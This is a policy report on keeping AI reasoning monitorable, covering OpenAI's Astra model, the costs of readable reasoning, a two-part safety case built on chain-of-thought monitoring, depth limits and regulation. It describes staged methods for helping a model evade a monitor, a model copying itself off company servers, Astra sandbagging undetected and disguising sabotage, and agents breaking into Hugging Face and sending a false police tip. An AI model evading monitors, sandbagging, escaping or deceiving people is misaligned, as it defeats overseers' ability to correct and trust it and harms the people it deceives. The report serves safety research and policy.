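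The Frontier Model Forum treats the rule against training on reasoning traces as provisional. It accepts that future research may support grading the reasoning, even if that makes models harder to monitor.

### Measuring, choosing and publishing

Korbak and colleagues want developers to test monitorability regularly and to weigh the results when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, a developer could go back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights.

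Suppose a checkpoint solves 76% of a set of problems and has a monitorability score of 0.70. After another month of training, the model solves 79%, but its monitorability score has fallen to 0.45. The developer can give up three percentage points of capability and keep the earlier version. A developer who tested only the finished model would have no earlier score to compare, and might have to repeat the month of training to find out what went wrong. The score should come from tests in which researchers know what the model did, not from a count of alarms.

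Korbak and colleagues also ask developers to publish the results, methods and limitations in their system cards. OpenAI does this for Astra and some earlier models. Guan and colleagues released most of OpenAI's test data so that other developers can run the same tests. Other companies publish related measurements. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report relied partly on tests of whether its models could keep things out of their reasoning, and Google DeepMind released a program for calculating opaque serial depth.

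Publishing a bad result doesn't oblige a company to act on it. OpenAI found that Astra was substantially less monitorable than Sol, said so in the system card and still released Astra. The release is compatible with the position paper, which recommends an overall judgement of risk, and OpenAI had evidence that Astra behaved better than Sol. But outsiders can't tell how large a drop in monitorability would have changed OpenAI's decision.

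The position paper also asks developers to explain in the system card why they went ahead with an architecture whose reasoning is hard to monitor. In Astra's case, news reports started the argument over recurrent depth, and Pachocki responded to them with his rough comparison to GPT-4.

### Whether users should see the reasoning

If users could read the chain of thought, many more people would be looking for problems, and researchers could check the company's claims. But some readers would dislike what they saw. Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant for a refund and sees, above the polite reply, the sentence "this person is probably lying about the broken zip". If the assistant's supplier trained the model not to write such sentences, a monitor checking for unfair treatment could lose its best evidence.

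Korbak and colleagues warn that showing a model's reasoning could put developers under strong pressure to make it "look safe" and avoid everyday legal and reputational risks. They recommend neither showing nor hiding it. The Frontier Model Forum leans further towards secrecy and declines to recommend public disclosure, so that developers don't feel pressure to "sanitize" the reasoning. Its members also have commercial reasons to prefer that position.

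OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought both to protect the reasoning from pressure to supervise it and to stop other companies from training their own models on the text. Pachocki calls the second reason secondary and says monitorability has "explicitly been the bigger priority" throughout development. Both reasons favour hiding the reasoning, so we can't tell from the decision which mattered more. OpenAI's continued effort to keep graders from seeing the reasoning is better evidence for his account, because hiding the text from rivals wouldn't require it.

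Keeping the raw reasoning secret makes it harder for outsiders to study. Redwood Research had only summaries of the GPT-5.6 models' reasoning in its study of hints, so it couldn't tell whether the models had failed to mention the hints or the summaries had omitted them. A company can reduce this problem by showing the raw text to a few outside testers, as OpenAI did when UK AISI examined Astra. Testers are unlikely to complain that the reasoning is rude, and their opinions needn't affect the reward. The public still has to trust testers chosen by the company.

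Developers of open-weight models can't hide a model's reasoning from users, because anyone who runs the model can read everything it writes. They still have to resist the pressure to train that reasoning to look presentable.

### What restraint costs

Readable reasoning is often longer, which makes it more expensive and slower for customers. Suppose a model could do a task with 20,000 tokens of compressed reasoning or 60,000 tokens of fuller reasoning. At $20 per million tokens, the fuller version costs an extra 80 cents per task, or $8 million over ten million tasks. At 100 tokens per second, it also takes nearly seven minutes longer. A developer might get some of the same benefit by using a smaller model that reasons for longer, but this requires extra computation, known as the monitorability tax.

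Monitoring also takes compute. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that monitoring Astra has a "significant compute cost." TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) mentions a 20% compute cost for monitoring OpenAI's own systems.

Developers may also have to give up more efficient architectures. A written token carries about 17 bits of information. If a model could instead pass itself a list of 8,192 16-bit numbers, it would have room for about 131,000 bits, though it would probably use only a fraction of them. Researchers call this dense internal language "neuralese". Semafor's *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) explains that neuralese can speed up a model's thinking but makes that thinking harder to read.

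The Frontier Model Forum advises developers, all else equal, to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning until interpretability methods offer similar insight. It suggests that a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. That choice is fairly easy because the gain is small, but the Forum gives less guidance on whether to reject a change that would halve the cost of running the model.

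A developer that avoids training on a model's reasoning also has to accept the faults in it. The model may insult customers in its reasoning, repeat itself or switch languages halfway through. The developer can correct the answer, or show users a cleaned-up summary written by another model, but the people who investigate alarms will still find the original text unpleasant or tiring to read.

All these burdens are harder to accept if competitors don't share them. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying Astra's looping and taking it further, until nobody could read the reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might.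 Pachocki has said he wants to prevent a "race into unmonitorability", which he blamed on "confused reporting".

A company may not achieve much by keeping its model's reasoning readable if its rivals don't do the same. If its model costs 30% more to run than a rival's, customers may switch, and the less readable model will end up doing much of the work. But readable reasoning can also be an advantage. Pachocki expects general AI progress to be "increasingly bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". If companies or governments refuse to release models they can't monitor, a developer with a readable model could release first.

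### A safety case in two parts

Whether keeping reasoning readable is worthwhile depends partly on how well that reasoning can support a claim that a model is safe. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, tries to use it as the basis for a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Developers have mostly argued that their models lack the ability to cause one, but Schulz expects this argument to fail as models improve. Developers would then have to argue that safeguards would stop the model, that the model would reliably choose not to do harm, or that a trusted AI system had judged it safe.

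Schulz proposes an argument with two parts:

1. Without writing out its reasoning, the model can't cause a catastrophe.
2. If written reasoning would let the model cause one, a monitor would detect that reasoning.

His main example is a model copying itself from the company's servers to an outside computer. The developer first shows that the model can't do this without writing out its reasoning, then that a monitor would catch it planning the escape in that reasoning. The chain of thought doesn't have to be completely faithful, as long as the model can't do the dangerous part of the thinking without the monitor noticing. The developer needs a separate argument for any catastrophe the model could cause without readable reasoning.

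For the first part, the developer runs the usual tests for dangerous abilities but stops the model from writing its reasoning. These tests can overestimate what the model can do without written reasoning if it works through the problem in its answer, so blocking the designated reasoning space isn't enough. They can underestimate the model if they don't allow for meaningless filler tokens, such as the strings of numbers that improved Astra's mathematics, or if the model fails on purpose.

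The second part requires the developer to try hard to make the model evade the monitor. Schulz recommends a procedure from Scott Emmons and colleagues that gives the model more help at each stage. The researchers tell the model how the monitor works, suggest ways to hide its reasoning, and give it unmonitored space to plan. They then search automatically for better strategies, and finally train the model against the monitor. Enough of that training lets a model evade the monitor completely, so the developer has to decide which stages count.

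Schulz's answer depends on how the developer will use the monitor. If the monitor has to stop a released model from doing harm, the model should fail to evade it even with every kind of help that could appear in a prompt, because a released agent may find and follow research papers that explain how to hide reasoning. If the developer uses the monitor only before release, to look for bad intentions, it can keep those papers out of the test. It is harder to decide how much training against the monitor to allow for. The developer would have to compare that training with any similar pressure during the model's real training, and Schulz says nobody yet knows how to do this rigorously.

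A rough formula shows how the two parts depend on each other. Let *s* be the chance that a harmful attempt succeeds without written reasoning, *r* the chance that it succeeds with written reasoning if nobody intervenes, and *m* the chance that the monitor misses the reasoning. If every alarm stops the attempt in time, then

*chance of success per attempt ≤ s + r × m*

With invented values of 0.1% for *s*, 40% for *r* and 2% for *m*, the limit is 0.9%. Most of that comes from the monitor's mistakes, so a better monitor would help. If a later model has an *s* of 5% and an *r* of 60%, and *m* stays at 2%, the limit is 6.2%, and halving the monitor's miss rate would lower it only to 5.6%. Even the earlier model's 0.1% may be too high if it can keep trying, since 1,000 independent silent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success, and the developer would have to rely on somebody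 noticing the failed attempts.

Recent models make it less safe to assume that a model needs its chain of thought for a dangerous task. Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, so a developer has to test whether it needs the chain of thought for each dangerous task.

Those tests are also harder to trust, because Astra was able to sandbag without detection when OpenAI told it to.

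The second part has held up better. Astra couldn't hide long mathematical reasoning from a full-context monitor, although it sometimes disguised sabotage that resembled its official work. So monitoring can still support an argument about harms that need a lot of unusual reasoning. For simpler harms, the developer needs other safeguards, such as limits on which systems the model can reach.

### Standards, disclosure and law

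Kokotajlo asked Pachocki to lead work on an industrywide standard for monitorability. Such a standard would solve the problem of competition only if companies could tell whether their rivals were keeping to it.

Redwood Research proposes that companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, and suggests opaque serial depth as the measure. Companies can calculate this figure before training, whereas monitorability tests require an existing model. A regulator or a group of companies could therefore set a limit before anyone spends money on a model that exceeds it.

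A limit on the depth of computation between written tokens could separate today's ordinary models from those that reason mostly in neuralese. The open reasoning models that Redwood Research examined all stay below a depth of about 17,000. A model with a depth of 8,600 per step would reach 8.6 million if it passed its internal numbers back to itself 1,000 times in a row without writing a token.

It is harder to draw a clear line for looped models, because a little looping is much like adding layers, so banning loops outright would make little sense. But Redwood Research points out that even doubling a model's depth would equal years of ordinary growth, so Pachocki's assurance that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's is less comforting. Depth is also a flawed measure. Redwood Research thinks it overstates the danger of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose design includes many small sequential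 operations that do little computation.

A company could stay under a depth limit and still ruin a model's reasoning by training on it. It could also train a shallow model on the output of a deep one, which might pass on some of the deep model's problems. Redwood Research wants companies to disclose that kind of training too, and recommends tracking depth alongside monitorability and no-CoT capability. draganover asks all frontier developers to publish how their models' no-CoT time horizons relate to perplexity, as OpenAI has done. Figures from several companies would help show whether Astra was unusual.

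Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI has, must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market. According to TNW, the report covers evaluations, safeguards and outside evaluators' findings, and includes five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. Officials can check these samples independently. However, the requirement TNW describes sets no minimum level of monitorability, and TNW points out that inputs and outputs are all that remain when a model stops writing down its reasoning.

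Britain is relying on cooperation for now. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements", but that it hopes the practices it develops with companies will later inform formal technical standards. The Frontier Model Forum's norms are also recommendations, and most include the words "all else equal" or "where appropriate".

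In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that advances in capability can't come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. They begin with the year's incidents, such as OpenAI agents breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face and Anthropic agents sending a false tip to a real police department. In a case like the false tip, investigators can learn from server logs what the agent sent, but they might need its reasoning to find out whether it misunderstood a test or meant to deceive the police, and whether its developer had any warning. Without that reasoning, it would be harder to decide who should answer for the harm.

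OpenAI has moved towards accepting limits on itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and treats full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal. Pachocki wants safety bars that apply to every developer, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, and says that in the meantime OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

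His essay gives no monitorability score, time horizon or detection rate at which OpenAI would stop. Without a published limit, a company must decide whether to accept each new decline in monitorability when it has already paid to train the model and wants to release it. A published limit could still be wrong, and a company might train its models to score just inside it.
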